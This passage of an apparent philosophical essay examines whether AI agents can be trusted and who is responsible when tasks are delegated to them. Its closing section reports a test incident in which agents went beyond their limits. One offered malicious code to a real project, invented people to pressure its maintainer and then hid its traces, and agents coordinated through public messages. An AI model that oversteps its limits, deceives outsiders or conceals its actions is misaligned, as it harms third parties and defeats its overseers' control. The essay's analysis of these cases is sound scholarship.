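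Buechner adds that Jack must be responsible for the task but need not be *morally* responsible for it. Otherwise, Buechner argues, Jack would morally wrong Jill whenever he failed, which seems too severe when the failure does her no harm. This reason is questionable, since breaking a promise to a friend can wrong them even if it does no harm. And if moral responsibility includes having to explain oneself, it isn't severe at all, because Jill can fairly ask Jack why he didn't do the task.

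Still, the qualification shows that "hold responsible" can mean either task responsibility or moral responsibility, and the argument works only if it has the moral meaning throughout. If trust only requires regarding the task as the trustee's job, the second premise is false, because Mara can regard the ordering as her agent's job without thinking that the agent could deserve blame. If trust requires a readiness to blame, the second premise is nearly a truism, but it is much less obvious that all trust requires such readiness.

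### Trusting the ground

Perhaps trust doesn't require responsibility in either sense. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have in a climbing rope, their own legs or the ground. They trust something in this sense when they rely on it and put its reliability out of mind. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but she doesn't trust it, because she examines it before each step. On firm ground she trusts it and walks along thinking of other things. This trust is a general disposition not to question, so it can survive a moment of doubt, and it comes in degrees.

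Nguyen agrees with Baier that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, but he thinks objects can betray us too. A walker who tests each step will be glumly disappointed if the ground gives way, while one who wasn't thinking about the ground will be shocked. People describe this shock in the language of betrayal, as they do when their memory falters or their hands shake. Nguyen thinks this is because we use trust to make outside things part of our own thinking and acting, so when one of them fails, it is as if a part of us had failed. He doesn't claim that the ground deserves moral criticism.

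By this test, Mara came to trust her agent when she stopped wondering whether the fridge was full. If the agent then failed, she might well feel more than disappointment, even if she thought nobody was to blame.

One objection is that apparent trust in an object is really trust in the people who made it. Nguyen discusses a version from Sanford Goldberg, on which someone who feels betrayed by a phone is really holding its manufacturer to account. Nguyen replies that people also trust the ground, which nobody designed, and that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, so confidence in the makers wouldn't amount to confidence in the systems.

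Other accounts also do without responsibility. As Zanotti and colleagues summarise their work on medical AI, Andrea Ferrario and colleagues think that a physician merely relies on a system while she keeps updating her beliefs about how well it performs, and trusts it once she relies on it without collecting more information. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and rejects the idea that trust is reliance with something added. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a basic trust in people, objects, our surroundings and our own senses, which comes before we can form justified beliefs at all. This may suit the commuter in the crowded station, but it fits Mara less well, since she presumably compared several products before giving one her vaccine orders.

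The drawback of denying the first premise in this way is that it changes which cases count as trust. If Kant's neighbours stopped checking whether he was on time, Nguyen would have to say that they trusted him, although Baier used them as her example of people who didn't. Parents who phone the babysitter every hour might not count as trusting her, even if they hold her responsible for the child and would feel betrayed if she left. Nguyen can accept these results because he doesn't want to replace the older accounts. He treats unquestioning trust as one form of trust and the trust that Baier, Holton and Hawley describe as another. But this doesn't rule out a narrower version of the argument, on which machines can't be trusted in the way that people can, and he gives no reason to reject that version.

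Trust creates another problem for a delegator like Mara, who has to supervise the agent to meet her own responsibility for the vaccine supply. If trust means not checking, then the more completely she trusts the agent, the harder it is for her to supervise it. But unquestioning trust is only a disposition, so she could still count the boxes once a week because of a calendar reminder, without feeling any doubt.

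### Should the word cover machines?

Some of this disagreement is about which meaning of "trust" is more useful. People already say that they trust a map app or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner. We can ask what a concept of trust should do for us, rather than whether these people speak correctly. It should help us distinguish trust from mere reliance, explain why people cooperate, make sense of how we feel when someone fails us, and define distrust. Accounts that limit trust to agents and accounts that include objects can both do this, in different ways. For example, Hawley treats distrust as a refusal to rely on someone's commitment, while Nguyen treats it as constant questioning. Either concept might serve if everybody knew which one a speaker had in mind.

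Many people won't know this, though, and critics of the wider use worry about what they will infer. Someone who hears that an AI system is trustworthy may think that it cares about her, or that the system, rather than the company that built it, is answerable when something goes wrong.

Defenders of the wider use of "trust" reply that if machines aren't the kind of thing we can trust, we can't distrust them either, and a suspicious user can only decline to rely on them. Yet people often have to use a system they are suspicious of. A nurse may have to work with the stock figures that Mara's agent reports because the clinic has no others, and it seems useful for her to be able to say that she distrusts them.

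This is a good point, but it doesn't show that we need the wider use. The nurse could say that the figures are unreliable, and if she suspects that the maker has tuned the agent to favour a supplier that pays the maker commission, she can distrust the maker. Philosophers can't settle by argument whether "I distrust the agent" would put more useful pressure on the company than "the agent is unreliable", because that depends on the effects of the words.

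### Morality without a mind

Another way to resist the argument is to accept that trust involves responsibility, but ask whether machines might be responsible enough. In the best-known attempt to bring machines into morality, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders define a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. To be an agent at all, a system must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. None of this requires free will or mental states. They call the result "mind-less morality". On this definition, a purchasing agent that leaves the next town without vaccine has done something morally bad, whether or not it is conscious.

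This is of limited help with trust, because Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They think an artificial agent can be the source of evil, and that we may correct, disconnect or delete it for that reason, even though it isn't morally responsible. So they accept the third premise. A defender of trust in machines who wants to use their view has to attack the second premise instead, by arguing that it can be fitting to hold something to a moral standard it isn't responsible for meeting. We do this to some extent with dangerous dogs, though muzzling a dog is quite different from resenting it.

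*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that Floridi and Sanders grant even moral agency too readily. Whether something looks like an agent depends on how closely we examine it. To a user, a program may seem to make its own choices. Its designer can see the table of rules that controls it, and if the program can't modify that table, it isn't a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders choose the user's level of description, and a critic can ask why the user's ignorance of the table should make the program a moral agent.

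Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp instead hold machines to obligations derived from their functions, in an account that *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) discusses. A heart ought to pump blood, though nobody would blame it for stopping. Similarly, an AI system ought to do what its designers intended, or to work in the way that makes people keep using it. It is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet these obligations. Which obligations matter depends on the case. A system that scores loan applications should be able to explain why it refused a mortgage, but explanations may matter less for a diagnostic system if patients couldn't follow them.

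If this is right, machines have obligations without having moral responsibility, and Mara can hold her agent to its function. But a shelf also has a function, so by this standard a shelf that can hold up a vase would be trustworthy, and Hawley uses this example to show what mere reliance is. The designers' intentions are also a worrying standard, because if the maker built the agent to favour a supplier that pays commission, the agent would be meeting an obligation when it overcharged the clinic.

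The third premise has a good deal of support. One argument is that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. In a program without feelings, avoiding pain would be an item on a list with a number attached. Zanotti and colleagues treat machines with consciousness and free will as a conjecture about the future. The argument would then apply to current machines, but might not apply to a different kind of machine.

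### Knowing that the task is yours

Buechner believes that no future machine could escape it. To see why, we need the model of trust that he published with Herman Tavani in 2011. Its central idea is a normative expectation. Mara has an ordinary expectation that the agent will order vaccine if she thinks it likely. She has a normative one if she also thinks that this is the expectation she *should* have of it. In the model, A trusts B with a task under five conditions:

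1. A normatively expects B to do the task;
2. B is responsible for doing it;
3. A is disposed to normatively expect that B will do it responsibly;
4. A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken;
5. once all this is in place, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The last condition uses the word "trust", so the list can't explain trust to someone who has no idea what it is. It is more useful for testing whether machines qualify, and the difficult condition for them is B's responsibility.

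The model addresses this difficulty with the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "diffuse default trust". A passenger in an airport trusts the mechanics to have serviced the plane, though she doesn't know who they are. She also trusts the personnel office to have hired good mechanics, and the managers to have supervised the personnel office. Her trust is a default because she holds it unless she has a reason not to, and it is diffuse because it spreads over a whole institution. Within such a zone of trust, a ticket machine can act as a surrogate for the airline's staff. A program that moves money for a bank likewise stands in for the people who run the bank, so a customer who entrusts a payment to the program is really entrusting it to those people.

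On this model, Mara can trust her agent because people are responsible for what it does. The third premise can still be true, since the machine's responsibility derives from theirs. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, distinguishes four levels of strength in this trust, which depend on how autonomous the machine is, how much the person risks, and whether the two interact directly.

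Buechner says that a machine is a surrogate only while it works properly, so a broken ticket machine no longer stands in for anyone. If the same is true of Mara's agent, the borrowing oddly means that the agent loses its claim to her trust when it fails, which is when she would want to say that it had let her down. She could still complain about the maker, but then the agent seems to play no part in the trust except as the maker's instrument.

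In 2025 Buechner argued that machines can't meet the conditions in their own right, because the trustee must know that it is responsible. He illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher John Perry. A shopper notices a trail of sugar on the supermarket floor and wonders who is spilling it, but the sugar is coming from a torn bag in his own cart. Even if the loudspeaker announced the name, height and coat colour of the man spilling sugar, the shopper wouldn't stop and look in his cart until he realised that he was that man.

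Buechner claims that an artificial agent can never have this thought. He follows Saul Kripke in holding that people understand the word "I" only because they are directly acquainted with their own selves, and he adds that a program has no self. Mara's agent could store the sentences "Purchasing agent 17 is responsible for the vaccine order" and "I am purchasing agent 17". But it wouldn't understand the second sentence, so it could know that agent 17 is responsible without knowing that *it* is. Buechner imagines a bug that makes one program conclude that the other party to a task should do it, so the task doesn't get done.

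A programmer could add a rule telling the agent to act whenever agent 17 has a task. Buechner admits that this may work in narrow situations, but he doubts that anyone could write enough rules to cover them all. Language-model agents count against this part of his argument. When Mara writes "You must order by Friday", her agent can make a plan and place the order without a special rule for that sentence. It can do a great deal even if it doesn't understand "you" and "I" in the full sense.

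It is still unclear whether responsibility requires this understanding, though blame plausibly does. A man with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that a certain driver ran someone over can't feel guilty about it until he learns that he was the driver. It is less clear whether anything similar applies to task responsibility, which is the only kind Buechner requires for trust. A nurse is responsible for a ward once she is on the night-shift rota, even if she hasn't read the rota yet. She needs to know about her assignment to do the job, but the agent's way of knowing might be good enough for that.

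The argument also depends on the claim that no program could have a self, or even simulate one. Buechner sketches his reasons in the article but leaves the full defense to a forthcoming book. A reader who thinks physical systems might be able to produce a self in more than one way has no strong reason yet to accept the claim.

A stricter version of the model requires A to trust herself too. It adds six conditions, which repeat the original five with A in place of B and define the result as self-trust. Buechner argues that someone who couldn't trust her future self to do what she now thinks right couldn't understand what it is to trust others. He thinks a surrogate can't borrow self-trust, so on the stricter version it is never rational to trust a machine. This is puzzling, because the new conditions apply to A, who is Mara in our example, and she has a self. They would rule out trust in her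 agent only if the trustee needed self-trust too, but Buechner's reasons for requiring it are mostly about what a person needs in order to trust someone else.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Those who accept all three premises still have to explain why trust seems so important when people hand work to machines. Fossa (2019), in *«I Don’t trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, answers that people trust one another through machines. Mara relies directly on her agent, and through it she trusts those who designed, made, sold and installed it.

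Fossa bases this on a difference between delegating to people and to machines. In Donati's summary of the argument, we need trust when we delegate to people because they can choose their own goals. A deputy could put her own interests before the school's, so the head teacher may hold her to account, ask her to justify herself and take offence if she betrays that trust. A machine has only the purposes its designers gave it, so if it fails, it has malfunctioned.

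This account works well for the story of the faulty update. The maker knew about the fault and told no one, so Mara can resent the maker rather than the program. It also explains why she can rely on a machine from a company she distrusts if she has tested it thoroughly. Fossa clearly separates trust from reliance, which removes the temptation to excuse the maker by blaming the software.

This view has an awkward consequence when the people behind the machine have done nothing wrong. Suppose the maker tested the agent very carefully, and it still reports an order that it never placed. Mara has been misled, but on this view nobody has broken her trust, and she should treat the false report much as she would a stuck fuel gauge. Many users would find that hard to accept, though they may be wrong. Nguyen's old rope also raises a problem for this view. Mara has to decide whether to keep leaving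 the orders to this particular agent, given its history, and her opinion of the maker answers only part of that question.

Zanotti and colleagues prefer to keep the word "trust" for machines but give it a different sense. They argue that trust in people and trust in AI are distinct notions with a common core. Both start from reliability, have an ethical side, and offer some assurance when a person is vulnerable. For AI, the ethical side concerns properties such as fairness and transparency, which reflect the values that people put into a system's design and use. They therefore reject the first premise for machines but not for people. In doing so, they give up the implication that a trustworthy system could answer for anything, which is the implication that worried critics of "trustworthy AI".

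Donati looks for a position between trust and mere reliance. She agrees that it may be a mistake to treat autonomous systems as moral agents, but thinks it is equally wrong to treat them as inanimate objects. A driverless car may have to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another, and its choice isn't like the collapse of a bookshelf. She suggests that trust lies on a spectrum, with artificial agents somewhere between people and things. So she rejects the first premise's sharp contrast between holding someone responsible and merely relying on them.

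Serious consequences alone can't put a machine on this spectrum. A bridge can kill more people than a car, and a landmine kills without being an agent. Donati anticipates the landmine example and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses a situation and decides whether to attack. That is a real difference, but she doesn't say what increases along the spectrum. If it is responsibility, the car must be slightly responsible for the pedestrian's death, which is hard to reconcile with her doubts about treating it as a moral agent. If it is only the difficulty of the decisions we leave to the machine, we have more reason to be careful about what we delegate, and the designers bear more responsibility, but the machine may be no closer to being a trustee in Holton's or Hawley's sense. Donati leaves this question for further work.

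## Who is responsible after a task is handed to an artificial agent?

If Mara's purchasing agent can't be held responsible for an empty fridge, most people would look for a human who can, such as Mara or someone at the company that made the agent. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, calls this the Standard View. It is easy to defend when someone was careless or a maker knowingly shipped a faulty update, but harder when everyone did their job properly and the agent did something nobody foresaw.

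### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, we can usually blame the manufacturer if it doesn't work as specified and the operator if she uses it badly. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while people are using it, so its behaviour may no longer match anything its makers wrote. The argument runs roughly like this:

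1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine itself isn't morally responsible.
4. So for some of the harms that learning machines cause, nobody is responsible, even though it seems that somebody should be.

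Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society has to face the gap.

A person's responsibility depends heavily on what they have to foresee. Mara can't know that her agent will falsely report an order on the third of March, but she can know that agents of this kind sometimes report work they haven't done, since users often complain about it. If she only has to foresee the kind of harm, far fewer harms fall into the responsibility gap than if she has to foresee the particular event.

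In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could pick the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commanding officer didn't choose the target either. Punishing the weapon makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons is wrong.

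Sparrow's argument about the officer is open to question. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will miss, and we hold her responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow considered this comparison but thought it failed for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. But the officer still chose to send that weapon, and it isn't obvious why she should be less responsible for that choice than for choosing to fire an inaccurate gun.

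In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap", which is specifically about punishment. When someone causes serious harm, people want to see the culprit suffer for it, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. Danaher argued that usually neither will deserve retribution, because robots can't deserve it and their makers often won't have done anything wrong enough. One danger is that the public will settle on a scapegoat. Compensation wouldn't close the gap, since a company can pay for an injury even if nobody deserves punishment. Someone who doesn't believe in retribution may see the gap as a reason to stop demanding it.

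### Denying, closing or accepting the gap

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, so no blame is missing. Other harms happen because designers, manufacturers or regulators allowed a machine to be too dangerous, and we can blame those people indirectly. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine's risks are higher than is morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard had also denied the gap in 2021, but on the grounds that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can extend to new kinds of technology.

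Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument is hard to reject if responsibility means blame. When a flood closes the road to Mara's clinic, nobody complains of a responsibility gap. But an agent that reports an order it never placed doesn't seem much like a flood. We would blame a person for doing that, which is probably why it seems that someone must be to blame. Those who believe in the gap have to explain why this impression is more than a habit we bring from dealing with people.

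Others accept that there are gaps and want to close them through design. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and her own moral role. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are four gaps, concerning blame, moral accountability, accountability to the public, and the active duty to prevent harm. Closing one may leave the others open. For example, if Mara's agent kept a perfect log, its maker could explain every missed order to her, but there might still be nobody to blame.

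Danaher himself argued in 2022 that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because we fail someone whatever we do. Suppose a hospital has two patients who need a ventilator and only one ventilator. A doctor who has to choose between them may carry the burden for years, and handing the choice to a machine could spare her without passing the burden to a colleague. This defence applies to few delegated tasks, because most, like ordering vaccine, don't involve tragic choices. Someone at the hospital also has to decide to let the machine choose, and people can ask that person to justify the decision.

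### Responsible as a principal

Porter bases her defence of the Standard View on the decision to delegate. In her main example, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Shadows from the trees delay the car's sensors. By the time the car alerts her to take over, she has too few seconds to react, and the car injures the child. Porter grants that in such a case nobody may have had enough control or knowledge at the moment of harm, but she denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

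Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Porter distinguishes two kinds of moral responsibility. If a harm is *attributable* to someone, others may morally appraise that person for it and ask for a justification. Whether the person is also *blameworthy* depends on how good the justification is. Porter thinks a harm can be attributable to a delegator, whom she calls a principal, even if the delegator did not foresee it and could not have prevented it once the task was under way.

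The harm is attributable to the principal because of her relation to the delegate. She authorises it to act in her name and take her place in doing the task, so Porter thinks the harm belongs to her as if she had caused it herself. She also sets the task going, but that isn't enough by itself, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Under the delegation axiom, the delegator is responsible for the completed task, and under Porter's principle she is also responsible for harm done along the way.

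An autonomous system has several principals. For a self-driving car, they include Jacinta, who hands over the driving; the regulators who approve the car for public roads; and the engineers who decide how it will behave and judge that it is ready. A computer scientist whose discovery was used in the sensors is not a principal, because she had no part in the decision to delegate.

To escape blame, a principal must not have been negligent. She must also have considered both the size of the risk and its ethics, including who bears it and whether they benefit. Finally, the delegation must serve a purpose good enough to justify the risk, which convenience is not. Jacinta bears some blame for the child's injury if she went out to enjoy her new car, even though nobody was negligent, but she may not if she chose the car to reduce pollution.

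Porter expects the objection that this demands too much. On attributability, she replies that asking people to answer for such a serious decision is hardly intolerable. The number of people to ask would also be limited, because she counts only those who make the final decision at each level, and the law could require them to put their names on record. On blame, she says that people with minor roles would bear only a small part of it. She also warns that a more lenient standard would encourage "agency laundering", where people hide their own responsibility behind a technology.

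A related objection is that this view would require a moral justification for every slightly risky act. Porter answers that the harms from these systems are serious even when unlikely, and that when thousands of copies are in use, many people face the same unlikely harm. To those who think no purpose could justify the risk, she points out that some systems save lives or spare people from dangerous work.

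Porter's case for attributability is convincing, mostly because it requires so little. Her standard for blame is harder to accept. Suppose Jacinta had driven carefully herself, purely for pleasure, and the child had run out in front of her. Most of us wouldn't blame her. So treating the harm "as if" Jacinta had caused it in person doesn't make her blameworthy, and Porter needs the further claim that risks from machines are worse. Her reasons include that machines fail in surprising ways and that being hurt by one may be especially distressing. But if the car drives more safely than Jacinta, she exposes pedestrians to less risk by letting it drive. Porter could count safety as a good purpose, although it would be odd if Jacinta's blame then depended on whether she was thinking about safety when she bought the car.

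### "The Rules"

Porter's remark about small parts of the blame suggests a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. A document called "The Rules", which a group of computing professionals and others began in 2010, rejects that picture. Over 50 people from nine countries had signed it by the time Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, used it to examine trust. Its five rules are, in short:

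1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with those who knowingly use it.
2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. Nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people become involved. Each person answers for the effects that she could reasonably foresee.
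3. People who knowingly use an artefact are morally responsible for that use.
4. To act responsibly, all these people must make a reasonable effort to consider the "sociotechnical system" around the artefact, which includes laws and customs as well as machines.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive its users about it, its foreseeable effects or the system it belongs to.

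The zero-sum rule makes sense if we separate blame from compensation. If the clinic has lost $900, every dollar the maker pays reduces what others owe. But a maker who knowingly shipped a faulty update is no less to blame if the shop that sold the agent also knew about the fault. The rule is aimed at what ethicists call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others.

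The Rules don't fully answer Matthias, however, because they cover only foreseeable effects. They hold nobody responsible for unforeseeable harm, while Porter holds the principals responsible.

Grodzinsky and colleagues find a trust relationship behind each responsibility. Developers have to trust their colleagues to take responsibility for the product. Users trust developers to make something that does what it is supposed to, even though most software comes with a disclaimer of all warranties, and developers trust users not to do anything bizarre with it. People who are affected by the product but don't use it (their term is the "penumbra") depend on its users. Mara's patients are in this position. The rule against deception also protects trust. When an Intel chip turned out to make errors when dividing certain numbers, the company at first played down the problem. Under pressure from engineers,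 it admitted the error and replaced the chips for free, and so regained trust.

In one of their cases, trust and responsibility change together. Attackers can bring down a website by flooding it with messages from many computers. They usually install the software for this secretly, so the computers' owners don't knowingly take part and aren't responsible for the attack. In 2010, supporters of the website WikiLeaks installed such software on their own machines so that others could use them against financial companies that had cut the site off. By installing it, they trusted the software's developers to pursue a shared goal, and they also became responsible for the attack because they had knowingly handed over control.

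### Trust through an artefact

Grodzinsky and colleagues take their account of trust from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. It has six principles:

1. Trust is a relation between a trustor and a trustee, either of which may be human or artificial.
2. It is a decision by the trustor to delegate something that matters to one of its goals.
3. It involves risk, and the less the trustor knows about the trustee, the more trust it needs.
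4. The trustor expects to gain.
5. The trustee may not know that the trustor trusts it.
6. Good results encourage the trustor to go on trusting.

For a program, the "decision" can be as simple as an if–then rule. The second principle comes close to equating trust with delegation, but people sometimes delegate reluctantly. If the director ordered Mara to use an agent that Mara thought unreliable, she would be delegating to it, but few people would say she trusted it. None of the principles mentions responsibility, so under them a trustee doesn't have to be able to answer for anything.

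The model then sorts trust by who trusts whom and whether they deal with each other in person or electronically. That gives eight types, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| Trustor and trustee | In person | Electronically |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts human | Mara trusts a nurse to count the boxes | Mara trusts a supplier she knows only by email |
| Human trusts artificial agent | A patient trusts a robot that helps her stand up | Mara trusts the purchasing agent |
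| Artificial agent trusts human | The robot trusts the patient to hold on | The purchasing agent trusts a clerk's confirmation |
| Artificial agent trusts artificial agent | Two robots trust each other to lift a crate | The purchasing agent trusts the booking program |

Artificial agents can therefore trust and be trusted, but under The Rules, only people are responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues reconcile these claims by applying The Rules only to trust between humans. They describe the artefact and the system around it as a medium through which people trust each other. This is close to Fossa's view that Mara trusts the makers through the machine, though Grodzinsky and colleagues don't deny that she can trust the machine as well.

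Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller revised the model after chatbots became common. In *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust* (2024), they observe that people can no longer always tell what they are dealing with. For example, an employee of a multinational company transferred $25 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The revised model adds an "unknown" participant, who may be the trustor or the trustee, and this creates four new types of electronic trust, for a total of twelve.

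The principles also needed changes because the older version assumed that an artificial trustor would represent risk explicitly, perhaps as a number. A chatbot may have no such number, and its apparent trust may only imitate behaviour in its training data. For the same reason, the developers can't be sure that the system will pursue the gain they intended.

The largest change is that, when the trustee is artificial, Wolf and colleagues now add the developers and any training data to the model. Mara may never think about the developers, but the model treats her as implicitly trusting them whenever she trusts the agent, whether or not they want to be involved. By "training data", Wolf and colleagues mean the raw material, and they count the people who clean and label it as developers. Much of this material may come from strangers who never heard of the agent and can't reasonably be held responsible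 for it. So Mara's trust depends on data for which only the developers, who chose to use it, can be responsible.

### Responsibility spread over a system

Grodzinsky and colleagues share responsibility among people who each did something they can answer for. Luciano Floridi considers a more difficult case, in which many harmless actions add up to a harm. Suppose the agents of twenty clinics each order vaccines a week early, for sensible reasons. Together they empty the regional warehouse, and a hospital can't vaccinate its newborns. In 2016, Floridi proposed that everyone and everything in the network that helped cause such a result should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. He called this "faultless responsibility".

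The idea comes partly from strict liability, the legal doctrine that someone may have to pay for damage without being at fault. It also draws on how a neural network learns, where a training program sends the error at the output back through all the connections that contributed to it. If everyone in a network knows that responsibility will come back to them this way, they have a reason to prevent the next failure.

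Floridi's proposal works best as a rule about who must help fix things. Blaming all twenty managers would be unfair, but it is reasonable to ask all of them to change how their agents order. The artificial members of the network are "responsible" only in the sense that somebody will correct them. The proposal therefore offers little to people who want retribution, and it does not establish which manager, if any, was careless.

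Anna Strasser asked in 2022 whether artificial agents could bear some of the moral responsibility. She accepts that they are very different from people, but thinks it might be reasonable to give them a share in certain interactions, for instance where they surpass their human partners in some relevant ability. Mara's agent can compare thousands of delivery records in a second, which she can't. But being able to do a task better than a person is different from being able to answer for it. In practice, people may also feel less responsible if the machine has a share. The zero-sum rule would forbid them from reducing their own share, but then it is unclear what giving the machine one accomplishes.

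Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that being responsible includes being able to explain one's decisions to the people they affect, whom he calls responsibility "patients". Mara owes her patients an explanation for the missing vaccine. If she can tell them only that the agent stopped ordering it, and not why, she has failed them, even if she isn't to blame for the shortage. This gives delegators a reason to avoid agents whose behaviour nobody can explain, however well those agents perform.

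In 2025, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein went further in treating responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines rather than a trait of individuals. On this view, a machine can take on some responsibilities. They want engineers to build ethical rules into it so that it can check its own decisions, since it may act too fast for people to supervise. Much of this is what we have called task responsibility. A program can have the job of refusing orders that would leave another clinic without vaccine. But having that job doesn't make the program a fitting target of blame if it fails, so the people who gave it the job still have to explain why they thought it could do it.

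### Down a chain of agents

When a task goes through several agents in a row, it matters exactly what each delegator passes on. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, but their framework treats the three differently. Authority should shrink at every step. Mara's agent can spend the clinic's money, but the booking program needs only the delivery address and a small courier budget, so the agent should pass on only those. Otherwise a fault at the end of the chain could empty the clinic's account.

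The framework holds each agent accountable for the whole of the task it accepted, including any parts it handed on. Suppose the booking program hires a courier firm's program, and the vaccine arrives warm. The booking program should have checked the courier's work and passed a signed record of it to Mara's agent. Mara's agent should have checked both the booking program's own work and whether it had checked the courier properly. If the clinic loses money, the agent's side claims it from the booking program's side under their contract, and the booking program's side tries to recover it from the courier. "Transfer" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the delegator keeps all of its responsibility when the delegate takes some on, as in Norman and Reed's logic.

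Responsibility is harder to assign when a task passes through a long chain of programs. Each program may follow any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through all of them. The person at the top can't reasonably be expected to inspect a program five steps away. Tomašev and colleagues fear an "accountability vacuum" and propose "liability firebreaks" to prevent it. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades.

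The proposal is a recent example of closing a gap by design, and it would help Mara get her money back. The framework lets agents put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail, but a program has no money of its own, so some person or company has to supply it. The deposit also settles only who pays, not who is to blame. If Mara is asked for fresh authority but can't judge what she is approving, she may become what Tomašev and colleagues, borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, call a "moral crumple zone", a person whose only function in the chain is to absorb liability.

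### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents the security challenge of finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

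Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, by means AISI hadn't imagined. As the delegator, AISI clearly counts as a principal in Porter's sense. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see what the models could do at their most capable. It also admits to several mistakes. Some of the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and none told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no monitoring designed to catch such actions as they happened. It had accepted the risk of internet access when it was testing earlier, weaker models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough.

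AISI's purpose was to find dangerous abilities before they reach the public, which is about as good a justification as a delegator could have. But on Porter's account, a good purpose doesn't excuse negligence. Under The Rules, AISI's responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen. AISI says the extent and severity of the behaviour surprised it, which is believable, and hindsight makes such behaviour look more predictable than it was. But AISI also admits that it should have reconsidered the risk sooner, which suggests that some of the behaviour was foreseeable. In a follow-up that October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

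The developer is responsible for how it trained the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic didn't open the internet connection, but it did train a model that would deceive strangers to finish a task. AISI explains that it hadn't thought it necessary to forbid such behaviour in models with alignment training, which is supposed to make them act as people intend. It had trusted the developers through their models, as Grodzinsky and colleagues describe, and the training didn't prevent the deception. In Anthropic's favour, it allowed an outside body to test the model without its safeguards, which is one way for a developer to find such faults.

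The model caused the deception, and a person who did the same would be to blame. A possible excuse is that it thought everything was part of the test, and AISI can't be certain when it understood that it was dealing with the real world. When someone publicly challenged its code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It was evidently trying to hide what it had done, but it might have done the same if it believed it was in a simulation. Knowing that the maintainer was real still wouldn't make it morally responsible, for the reasons that led even Floridi and Sanders not to hold machines responsible. People can retrain the model or restrict what it can reach, and they are responsible for deciding which to do.

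Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which ignorance is a much stronger excuse. Claude models broke into real systems during tests after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. A person misled in this way would have a good defence, and the people who set up the tests would have more to explain than that person.

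One detail of the AISI case doesn't fit a chain of delegation. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. None of these agents had delegated anything to another, so they had no agreement under which one could hold another to account. We can trace each agent back to AISI separately, but to understand what they did together we have to look at the whole network, as Floridi recommends.

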